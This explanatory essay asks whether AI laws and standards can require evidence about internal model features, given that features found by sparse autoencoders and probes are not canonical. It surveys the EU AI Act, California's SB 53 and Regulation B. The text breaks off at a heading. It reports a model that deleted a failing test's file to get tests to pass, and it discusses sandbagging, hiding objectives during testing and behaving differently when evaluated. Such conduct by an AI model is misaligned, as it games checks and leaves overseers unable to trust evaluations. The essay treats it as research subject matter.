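# Can Standards and Regulations Refer to Internal Model Features That Are Not Canonical?

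## What an internal feature is and what it means to be canonical

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a neural network to try to explain how it turns inputs into outputs. Some proposals for governing AI would legally require developers to use *internal evidence* (evidence from a model's inner workings and not only from its outputs) to show that a model lacks some dangerous property. Such evidence usually concerns *features*, which are properties of the input that researchers take a model to represent internally. For example, a model might have a feature for Korean text or for insecure code.

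An invented example of such a rule is "The model shall have no active deception feature", which has the same form as a ban on lead in paint. Lead is an element, so two laboratories with different instruments measure the same substance. To apply the model rule, an inspector would need to know what counts as a feature, which feature is the deception feature, and how strongly it must respond to be "active". The answers depend on tools that the inspector chooses and configures. Two competent inspectors can configure them differently and find different features, which is roughly what researchers mean when they say that features are not *canonical*.

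Anthropic researchers pointed out in a 2026 post on lie detectors that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false, so a lie detector would miss part of what most legislators would mean by "deception." Deception also depends on intent, on what someone is trying to make someone else believe. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* treats the question of how descriptions of intent relate to descriptions of the algorithm a model runs as unsolved.

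### Activations, neurons and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, often thousands of them, for each token. These numbers are called *activations*, and the list is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per number. After training, the model's weights stay the same across inputs, but its activations change with each input. A rule about an "active" feature is therefore also a rule about some set of inputs, because a feature can be inactive on ten thousand test prompts and active on the next.

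Few neurons, the individual entries in such a list, respond to only one kind of text. An inspector who looked for a feature in the obvious place, a single neuron, would therefore be unlikely to find one that responds to deceptive text and nothing else. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to websites). Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, are also polysemantic.

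The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, or mixture of neurons. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The small overlaps between them do little harm as long as few features are present at once. This is usually true of ordinary text, where a passage of Korean, for example, is rarely also an HTTP request.

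This is the working sense of "feature", but a drafter could not copy it into a statute as a definition. Sharkey and colleagues, who include researchers from most of the groups active in the field, concede that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition.

### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions, somebody has to find the directions. The best-known tool for this is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. It has two halves. For an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries, the encoder computes

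$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(E\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{p})$$

and the decoder computes

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = D\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{q}.$$

Here $E$ is a table of learned weights with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and $\mathbf{p}$ is a list of $m$ learned offsets. The function $\sigma$ turns negative results into zeros. The output, $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$, is a list of $m$ numbers, most of them zero. Each position in the list belongs to one *latent*, a learned unit of the SAE, and latent $i$ is active on an input when $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is above zero. The decoder table $D$ has $n$ rows and $m$ columns, and column $i$ is latent $i$'s direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation, then adds the results and a second list of offsets, $\mathbf{q}$, to get $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, a reconstruction of $\mathbf{x}$.

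Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})).$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many latents at once. In the simplest version, $S$ is the sum of the latent activations and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers also fix the length of every decoder direction at one. Otherwise, the network could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking the latent activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. A common variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latent activations for each input.

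The analyst chooses two main settings. The first is the *dictionary size* $m$, where the dictionary is the full set of latents in one SAE. The second is sparsity, which is controlled by $\lambda$ or $k$. A stronger penalty leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that the analyst chooses the number of latents, whereas a model's architecture fixes its number of neurons.

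Reconstruction error does not determine how many latents a dictionary should have either. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents. The error fell at every step, from 2.72 to 1.14, without levelling off. A dictionary with one latent for every data point could reconstruct all the data without explaining any of it. Even large dictionaries still lose a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

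A latent is a unit of the tool, and it may or may not match a feature of the model. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's published assessment of that model, includes a case that shows how the two can differ. The model was told to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, and it deleted that test's file. On roughly a tenth of the tokens, a second interpretability tool, which turns activations into short English descriptions, produced descriptions about being graded. The SAEs had active latents for knowingly breaking a rule, but the researchers found none for awareness of a grader. They were inclined to trust the second tool and suspected that their SAEs were too small to have learned one. The model would have complied with a rule that banned any active "grader awareness" latent.

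### Probes, circuits and activation patching

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property that analysts have chosen in advance. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues) trained one kind of probe on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and another on short role-play scenarios, then tested whether they still worked on more realistic deception by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A probe needs no dictionary, but it depends on labelled examples, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. One probe also doesn't cover every kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, a universal probe raised AUC, a detection score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, by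 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception in hindsight raised it by 0.108.

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers credit with producing one particular behaviour. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced a circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 Small that lets the model finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Which components belong to a circuit depends on how much of the behaviour the analyst wants it to explain.

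In *activation patching*, the analyst runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", copies an activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris. If it does, the model was using information in that activation. A probe alone cannot show this, because it may detect information that is in the activations but does not affect the output.

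### What canonical means

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. *Unique* means that there is only one such set. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this precise for SAEs by requiring a guarantee that separate trainings on unlimited data give approximately the same dictionary, apart from the order and signs of its entries. *Complete* means that the set leaves out no feature, and *atomic* means that no unit in it breaks down into simpler ones.

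An inspector would want all three properties. Without uniqueness, a colleague may hold a different list. Without completeness, the inspector cannot infer an *absence claim* (a claim that the model lacks some property) from the property's absence from the list. A small example shows how a lack of atomicity would affect an inspection. Leask and colleagues take the example from *The "Strong" Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, an essay by the Google DeepMind researcher Lewis Smith (2024).

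Suppose a model represents coloured shapes. There are three colours (red, green, blue) and three shapes (circle, square, triangle), and every input has one of each. One dictionary has six latents, one per colour and one per shape, and a blue square activates two of them. Another has nine, one for every combination, and a blue square activates only the "blue square" latent.

Both dictionaries can reconstruct the data perfectly. Let $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ be the model's directions for blue and square, each of length one and at right angles, so that a blue square produces the activation $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{s}$. The six-latent dictionary rebuilds it from two latents with activation 1 each. In the nine-latent dictionary the "blue square" direction is $(\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{s})/\sqrt{2}$, where the division keeps its length at one, and an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ gives back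 exactly $\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{s}$. The reconstruction error is zero both times, so only the penalty differs:

$$\text{six latents: } \lambda(1+1) = 2\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{nine latents: } \lambda\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\lambda$$

The nine combinations have the lower loss, so training tends towards them when the dictionary has room for them, which a dictionary with six places does not. The analyst's choice of dictionary size therefore determines whether there is a latent for "blue". An inspector who looked for one in the larger dictionary would not find it and might certify that the model has no blue feature, although the model represents blue in a third of its inputs.

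The result depends on the data. If the blue is strong and the square faint, say 1 and 0.5, the single "blue square" latent can only rebuild the activation with a squared error of at least 0.125. Whether the lower penalty makes up for that error depends on $\lambda$. One can also ask why colour and shape should count as truer units than coloured shapes. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Composed Features in Small Toy Models*, built artificial data from two pairs of features and found that their SAEs mostly learned the combinations. A commenter replied that the combinations were the natural units in the first dataset, because the features never varied separately, and one of the researchers agreed. The experimenters knew which features they had started from, but nothing in those activations marked them as the real ones.

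### Feature splitting

The best-known sign of the problem in real models is *feature splitting*, in which several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues observed it with base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, which was active on every part of a base64 string. At 4,096 latents there were three. One responded mostly to letters within base64 and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded more to strings that decode into readable text. At 16,384 latents there were many more.

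None of these dictionaries is mistaken. The three latents together respond to about the same text as the single one, and the finer distinctions reflect real differences in what the model predicts next. But a rule that named "the base64 feature" would identify one latent in the first dictionary and no particular latent in the second. An inspector who monitored only the letters latent in the second dictionary would miss some of the base64 in a text. Deception may well be split across several latents too. *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession*, a small study posted on a forum, compared the answers of a model trained to deceive and found 43 latents that distinguished concealing from confessing. Some of these latents reflected phrasing that was already present before the deceptive training.

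Latents can merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, so they don't always form a branching tree. The dictionary also changes with the random seed and the training data.

### True units, present tools and the needs of a rule

People who argue about such rules tend to treat three questions as one: whether a model has true units, whether current tools find them, and whether a rule needs them. One can answer yes to any of these and no to the others.

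Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether features are a model's true units or only a convenient description. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the best case that true units exist. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed, well-behaved set, and that every combination of $K$ features occurs, with strengths that vary freely. They prove that no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer features per input, and that any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many. The theorem does not apply to the coloured shapes because they break its assumptions: nothing is red and blue at once, and colour and shape always have equal strength. As Peng and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem does not show that real models meet the assumptions.

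Lewis Smith thinks there is good evidence that some concepts correspond to directions, but doubts that a model's whole computation comes down to such directions. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that its title should have called this stronger claim wrong. A chess program can move its knights correctly without containing a direction that stands for the rule about knights, because its ability may come from many parts working together. If a disposition to deceive were like that, a model could have the disposition without a deception feature, and it would comply with the imagined rule.

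Leask and colleagues present their results as evidence against using SAEs to find canonical units, but remain uncertain whether such units exist. Two SAEs may disagree because the method is weak, even if there are canonical units to find. Agreement between them is not conclusive either, because two SAEs with the same sparsity penalty can share the same bias towards combinations.

Whether a rule needs true units depends on what it asserts. "The model has no deception feature" is a claim about everything inside the model, so a list of latents can support it only if the list is complete. For a rule that says "This probe, on these prompts, reads below this value", it is enough that two laboratories get the same reading and that someone has good reason to think the reading bears on harm. Leask and colleagues themselves hold that SAEs can be useful without being canonical, provided that users choose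 the dictionary size to suit the task.

The kind of document that contains the requirement also matters. A law, which here includes regulations that an agency makes under powers from a legislature, binds everyone it covers, and courts or agencies can penalise a breach. A technical standard is a detailed specification from a standards organisation, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Companies follow it by choice unless a law or contract makes it compulsory, but under some laws, a product that follows a named standard is presumed to meet the law's general requirements. Guidance is a regulator's explanation of how it reads the law and what evidence it expects. It does not normally bind anyone, and a regulator can revise it far faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

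The organisation that tests, inspects or certifies a product against these texts is often a *conformity assessment body*, which may be a private company and does not write the requirements itself. If neither the law nor the standard says whether to use a dictionary of 4,096 latents or one of 131,072, each body has to decide for itself, and a developer can choose the body whose dictionary gives its model the better result.

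## What current rules ask about the inside of a model

None of the main AI laws now in force in the European Union or the United States names an internal feature or mentions latents, probes or circuits, and none sets a value that a measurement of a model's activations must reach. The closest provisions require a developer to describe how a model works, require someone to explain an output or a decision, give an outsider access to the model, or attach legal consequences to a measured quantity.

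The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains all four. The EU amended it in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke marks the changes in its copy of the amended text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act has separate duties for two groups. *High-risk AI systems* are systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, policing or credit decisions, and safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. *General-purpose AI models* are models that can serve many purposes, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The most capable count as models "with systemic risk" and carry extra duties.

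The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Amendments to the AI Act postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

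### Descriptions of how a model works

The company that develops a high-risk system, which the Act calls its provider, must keep technical documentation. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, "as applicable" to the system. Point 2(b) covers "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices, what the system optimises for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". Point 2(e) adds an assessment of "the technical measures needed to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs" by the system's users.

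The phrase "the relevance of the different parameters" is the closest the Act comes to mentioning an internal feature, and its meaning depends on the kind of model. In a simple credit scorecard, a parameter might be the number of points for each year at the same address, and a lender can easily list how much each one matters. In a language model, the parameters are the weights, and there may be hundreds of billions of them. The Act uses the word in this sense in its exemption for open-source models, which applies to those "whose parameters, including the weights", are public. Nobody could usefully state the relevance of each weight, so a provider could instead write about input variables, layers or SAE latents. Annex IV does not specify which, so two providers could both comply with descriptions that no regulator could compare. One can test whether two analysts would describe the same model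 in the same way, but the Act does not require that test.

The phrase also appears in Annex XI, the corresponding list for general-purpose models, so it already applies to large language models. In practice the expectations seem modest. The Commission's official documentation form includes this point in a general description of training, and its sample answer covers how the developer initialised the weights and which algorithm adjusted them.

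Developers of the most capable models can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies that do not follow it must show compliance by other adequate means. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* (Future of Life Institute copy) covers severe risks and requires developers to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time a model goes on the market.

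Measure 7.3 requires the report to include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", an account of how the developer ran and scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These are mostly records of behaviour. But the chapter defines a model evaluation simply as a technique for assessing systemic risk, so a developer that ran a deception probe for this purpose would apparently have to report the result. This gives a cautious company's lawyers a reason to advise against running one, since without a probe there would be no result to report.

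Under Measure 7.5, the report must also cover changes that affect how well safeguards work. One example is a model whose chain of thought, the text it writes to work through a problem before answering, has become "less legible by humans". The two measures mention no other part of a model's reasoning, and this text may not match what happens in the model's activations.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but lets them choose most of the technical content. If a developer promised in its framework to check certain latents before each release and then failed to do so, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about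 catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A published claim that a model has no deception feature could therefore have legal consequences, although the Act doesn't require developers to make such a claim. New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports.

### Explanations of outputs and decisions

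Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Under Article 14(4)(c), the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". An SAE could be one of those tools, but so could a confidence score or a chart of the most influential inputs. Because the article refers to "available" tools, a provider can hardly be required to explain much more than existing tools can.

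In both articles, the output is the thing to interpret. A radiologist may interpret a system's warning correctly by knowing that nine in ten such warnings are right, without knowing anything about the system's activations.

Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a high-risk system's output the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The deployer, such as a bank or an employer, must provide these explanations but often has no access to the model's weights. The partial postponement of the Act does not cover Article 86, so formally the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify stand-alone systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right before then.

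Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted these words in the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that giving the person a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might comply by telling the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. A company can work that out by changing the inputs and observing the output.

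South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to explain the results of high-impact AI and the main criteria behind them, as far as technically feasible.

Voluntary standards documents give more detail about methods. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and recommends that organisations explain and document their models. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI suggests several techniques, including analysis of embeddings (the vectors that represent pieces of text inside a model) and gradient-based attributions (which estimate how much each input affected an output). ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 technical specification from two international standards bodies, matches methods of explanation to the needs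 of different audiences. These documents let organisations choose among techniques, so two competitors can use different ones and both follow the guidance.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The closest precedent for a binding rule about a model's reasons is a US requirement, dating from the 1970s, that lenders tell rejected applicants why they were refused. Regulation B sets out the details and covers both business and personal credit. BankersOnline's *Part 1002* reprints it with the official interpretation. A lender must give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal, and telling applicants that they failed to reach the required score is not enough. Under the official interpretation, the reasons must relate to factors that the scoring system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The interpretation also states that giving more than four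 reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

But how does a lender find the principal reasons for a score that adds up many factors? The interpretation expressly declines to require any one method. It describes two acceptable ones, and both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average:

$$\text{gap on factor } j = \text{average points on factor } j - \text{applicant's points on factor } j.$$

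The largest gaps are the reasons. In one method, the average covers applicants who only just passed. In the other it covers all applicants. Suppose that the pass mark is 90 and an applicant scores 75:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 28 | 30 | 2 | 42 | **14** |
| Level of debt | 18 | 27 | **9** | 24 | 6 |
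| Length of credit history | 12 | 13 | 1 | 22 | **10** |
| Recent credit applications | 17 | 21 | **4** | 19 | 2 |
| Total | 75 | 91 | 16 | 107 | 32 |

A lender that gives two reasons and compares the applicant with those who just passed will name the level of debt and recent credit applications. A lender that compares the applicant with all applicants will name payment history and length of credit history. The two lists share no reasons, even though both lenders used the same scorecard and refused the same person with the same score. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because people who only just pass may well have short, patchy credit histories and make up for them with low debt. The choice of comparison group also affects what the applicant does next, since someone given the first list may try to pay off debt, while someone given the second may focus on paying on time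 and waiting.

Both letters can be lawful. The interpretation also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either named method. Because the two can differ this much, lenders have considerable choice of method. The underlying statute also protects creditors from civil liability when they act in good faith in line with an official interpretation, according to an older edition from the Federal Reserve Board, which used to run Regulation B.

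More complex models make the selection harder. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over Regulation B in 2011, told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that using an opaque model did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. It also warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may not be possible with some models. SAE reconstructions have a similar weakness because they only approximate a model's activations.

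The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page, along with 66 other documents. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a law firm's digest, reports that the 67 documents included several on credit refusals by AI or complex models. Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents* attributes the withdrawal to a general policy that the bureau should reissue even lawful guidance only if it is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance. Regulation B and its official interpretation remain in place, so lenders who use complex models must still give specific reasons when they refuse credit, but they no longer have the bureau's guidance on how that requirement applies to such models.

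Regulation B shows that a law can require reasons from inside a scoring system even when there is no single correct list of them. This works partly because the lender and the regulator agree on what the factors are. "Level of debt" is a column in the lender's data, and only its ranking is in dispute. By contrast, two analysts using different sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may not have the same list of candidates to rank. It also helps that lenders use the letters giving these reasons only to explain one decision to one applicant, not to certify that the scorecard lacks some dangerous property.

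### Access to weights and activations

Rules that give outsiders access go deeper into the model than rules about descriptions or explanations. When a *notified body* (a conformity assessment body with official authorisation) examines a high-risk system, Annex VII entitles it to see the trained model, "including its relevant parameters". It must first exhaust all other reasonable means of checking and give reasons for its request. Few stand-alone systems will face such a request, because in most categories the provider carries out the assessment itself. National authorities have a similar right to source code, also as a last resort.

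For general-purpose models, the Commission can get access to the inside of a model much earlier. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the documents it has obtained are insufficient to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through programming interfaces "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this can include the model's weights and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and may require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations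 and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

The regulation does not define "system state", but the natural reading includes activations. Probes and SAEs require inspecting activations, and activation patching requires modifying them. An inspector from the AI Office could therefore lawfully do most of what an interpretability researcher does.

The regulation contains no rules about how to analyse what the inspector finds. The Commission must specify the tools and conditions through which the provider gives access, but it does not have to publish a dictionary size, a training set for the SAE or a threshold. It can appoint independent experts, and two experts could choose different dictionaries. Under Article 93, the Commission can request mitigation measures if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". If the Commission then proposed a fine, the provider would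 have at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider could argue that its own SAE, with other settings, does not find a latent that the experts reported. Neither the Act nor the regulation explains how to settle that disagreement.

There is little practice under these rules so far. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the AI Office's first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk were asked extra questions.

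Appendix 3.4 of the code of practice's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to give their evaluation teams adequate access, including, "as appropriate", access to "model activations, gradients, logits" (logits are the raw scores from which a model picks its next word). Appendix 3.5 extends adequate access to independent external evaluators. The chapter's examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps human users, but not interpretability. The examples of safety mitigations in Measure 5.1 also leave out interpretability, and the closest is the use of emerging techniques for making chain-of-thought reasoning transparent. A developer may therefore have to give evaluators access to activations, though the code does not require the evaluators to analyse them.

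### Measured properties

The table sorts the main provisions by what they demand, with their status in December 2026.

| Demand | Provision | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Description | AI Act, Annex IV, points 2(b) and 2(e) | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Description | AI Act, Annex XI | In force |
| Description | Code of practice, Model Report | Voluntary |
| Description | California's SB 53 | In force |
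| Explanation | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14(4)(c) | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Explanation | AI Act, Article 86 | In force on paper |
| Explanation | Regulation B | In force; guidance on complex models withdrawn |
| Explanation | NIST framework and ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Voluntary |
| Access | AI Act, Annex VII | Takes effect with the high-risk duties |
| Access | AI Act, Article 92, and Regulation 2026/1755 | In force |
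| Access | Code of practice, Appendix 3.4 | Voluntary |
| Measured property of training | AI Act, Article 51 | In force |
| Measured property of outputs | AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Measured property of activations | None | None |

Article 51, which has the clearest number in the Act, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Two competent engineers with the training records should arrive at roughly the same count. Even so, the Act lets the Commission set methods of measurement and calculation so that companies' training documentation is comparable. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them, but leaves common methods to be developed later with measurement institutes.

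In these rules, "deception" always refers to behaviour. The code of practice defines it as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". SB 53 requires developers to report an incident in which a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The duty applies only if the model does this outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An investigator can look for such an incident in logs and transcripts. There is a separate dispute about whether those records are enough, or whether some duties depend on internal evidence that nobody can yet supply.

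The code also requires developers to define measurable risk tiers. They must base the tiers on capabilities and may add tendencies in behaviour or "other suitable metrics", so a developer could include an internal measurement in a tier. The measurement would then have to be reproducible, which the code defines as giving consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. An SAE finding could meet this definition and still depend entirely on the dictionary, because a laboratory that reruns the original code also reuses its dictionary size and random seed. The code lists rerunning evaluations under varied conditions only as one example of how to show that a result is accurate.

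A requirement about internal features might not need a new statute. Article 11 allows the Commission to amend Annex IV "in light of technical progress", and Article 53 gives it a similar power over Annex XI. Article 55 already requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". If a standards body published a protocol for deception probes and leading developers adopted it, the AI Office could argue that Article 55 covered it. A developer could reply that a method with unstable results does not reflect the state of the art.

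Harmonised standards are another possible route. These are European standards that the Commission requests, and following one brings a presumption of compliance. The Commission's request for the AI Act includes standards on transparency and human oversight, but according to White & Case, many of the technical standards and guidelines for high-risk systems were still in development in July 2026. For general-purpose models, the code of practice serves in place of a harmonised standard until one exists. Its drafters recommended regular reviews of the safety chapter, for example every two years, so a clause about internal evidence would probably be quickest to add, and easiest to remove, in the code.

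## Deciding whether a rule needs evidence from inside the model

Before choosing a measurement, a drafter has to decide what the rule must establish. A requirement that a model be "safe" can contain several claims, and behavioural tests support some of them much better than others.

### Types of claim

The easiest thing to prove about a model is that it has some capability. If it breaks into a test server once, that proves it can, and nobody needs to look at its activations.

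A bound on behaviour takes more work. Suppose a rule says that a customer-service model must misstate the refund policy in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Testers can run $n$ independent conversations. If they see no misstatement, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

so about 3,000 clean conversations are enough. This assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both.

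A claim that something is absent, such as "the model has no hidden objective", covers every input, including those nobody has tried. A model could also have such an objective for a long time before acting on it.

Some absence claims look like capability claims. One example is "The model cannot help to design a pathogen", because a low score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it is underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some models to underperform and another tried to pick them out from a mixed set. The second team misjudged most of the models, but training on a single correct answer brought out the full ability of every underperforming model. This training sometimes also improved models that were not underperforming, which makes sandbagging harder to detect but matters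 much less to a regulator who only wants to know what a model can do. A rule about capability ceilings can therefore rely on behavioural tests if it lets testers train the model as well as question it. Taylor and colleagues warn, however, that deliberately trained underperformance may be easier to undo than underperformance that arises on its own.

### When two models leave the same record

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that behavioural tests can establish capabilities and set bounds on bias or robustness. They argue that these tests cannot verify the absence of hidden objectives or deception, because a model that hides either one during testing leaves the same behavioural record as a model that never had it.

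A little probability shows how much follows from this. Let $p$ be an inspector's initial probability that a model has a hidden objective. Let $a$ be the chance that a model with one passes the tests, and $b$ the chance that a model without one passes. After a pass, the probability of a hidden objective is

$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}.$$

If the model hides its objective perfectly, $a$ equals $b$ and the result is still $p$, so the inspector learns nothing from the tests, no matter how many the model takes.

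Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that if a model can respond to signs that it is being tested, a finite set of behavioural tests cannot single out one account of its aims from all those that fit the results. Santos-Grueiro also used ordinary fine-tuning to train a small Llama model to comply when a prompt was openly an evaluation and to behave differently when the same purpose was only implicit. Behavioural tests still find failures and bound behaviour under the tested conditions.

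The problem can arise even if the model never recognises a test. If a dangerous behaviour depends on a condition found in one prompt in a million, 10,000 random prompts will miss it 99% of the time. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that when the condition is this rare, black-box testing, which uses only inputs and outputs, cannot reduce its error below a certain level, and that probing the model's internals can. But the inspector would first need a probe that detects the right condition.

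### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu also argue that governments already demand proof of such absences. They coded 21 governance instruments, from binding laws to voluntary codes, including one vetoed bill and the safety frameworks of AI companies. For each, they compared the level of model access that the accepted evidence assumes with the level that independent evaluators can normally get. They call the shortfall the *audit gap*. Their scale of access starts with sending prompts and rises through reading documents, seeing activations, and having all the weights and training data, to the special powers of state bodies.

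An instrument is green if there is no gap, amber if a negotiated access arrangement could close the gap, and red if evaluators do not have the necessary access at any scale. Sixteen rows are amber and three are red. Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme is part green and part amber, and a UN resolution has no colour. The text gives a total of four red rows, but that total seems to include California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, twice.

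The coding rests heavily on judgement, which Seth and Sankarapu partly acknowledge, and they checked only four of the 21 rows against primary legal texts. Their table lists both California's SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act as accepting behavioural tests and documents, yet they code SB 53 red and Article 55 amber. Their reason is that SB 53 implicitly assumes developers can show the absence of hidden objectives. But SB 53's duties to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents do not require anyone to show that. Seth and Sankarapu also say SB 53 has no civil penalties, although it does.

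The inventory therefore does not establish that current law requires proof about hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu concede that many of these instruments may deliberately require an accountable process rather than a verified result. Their logical point still matters to someone writing a new rule, because a clean test record will not prove compliance with a rule that says "no hidden objective".

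### The auditing game

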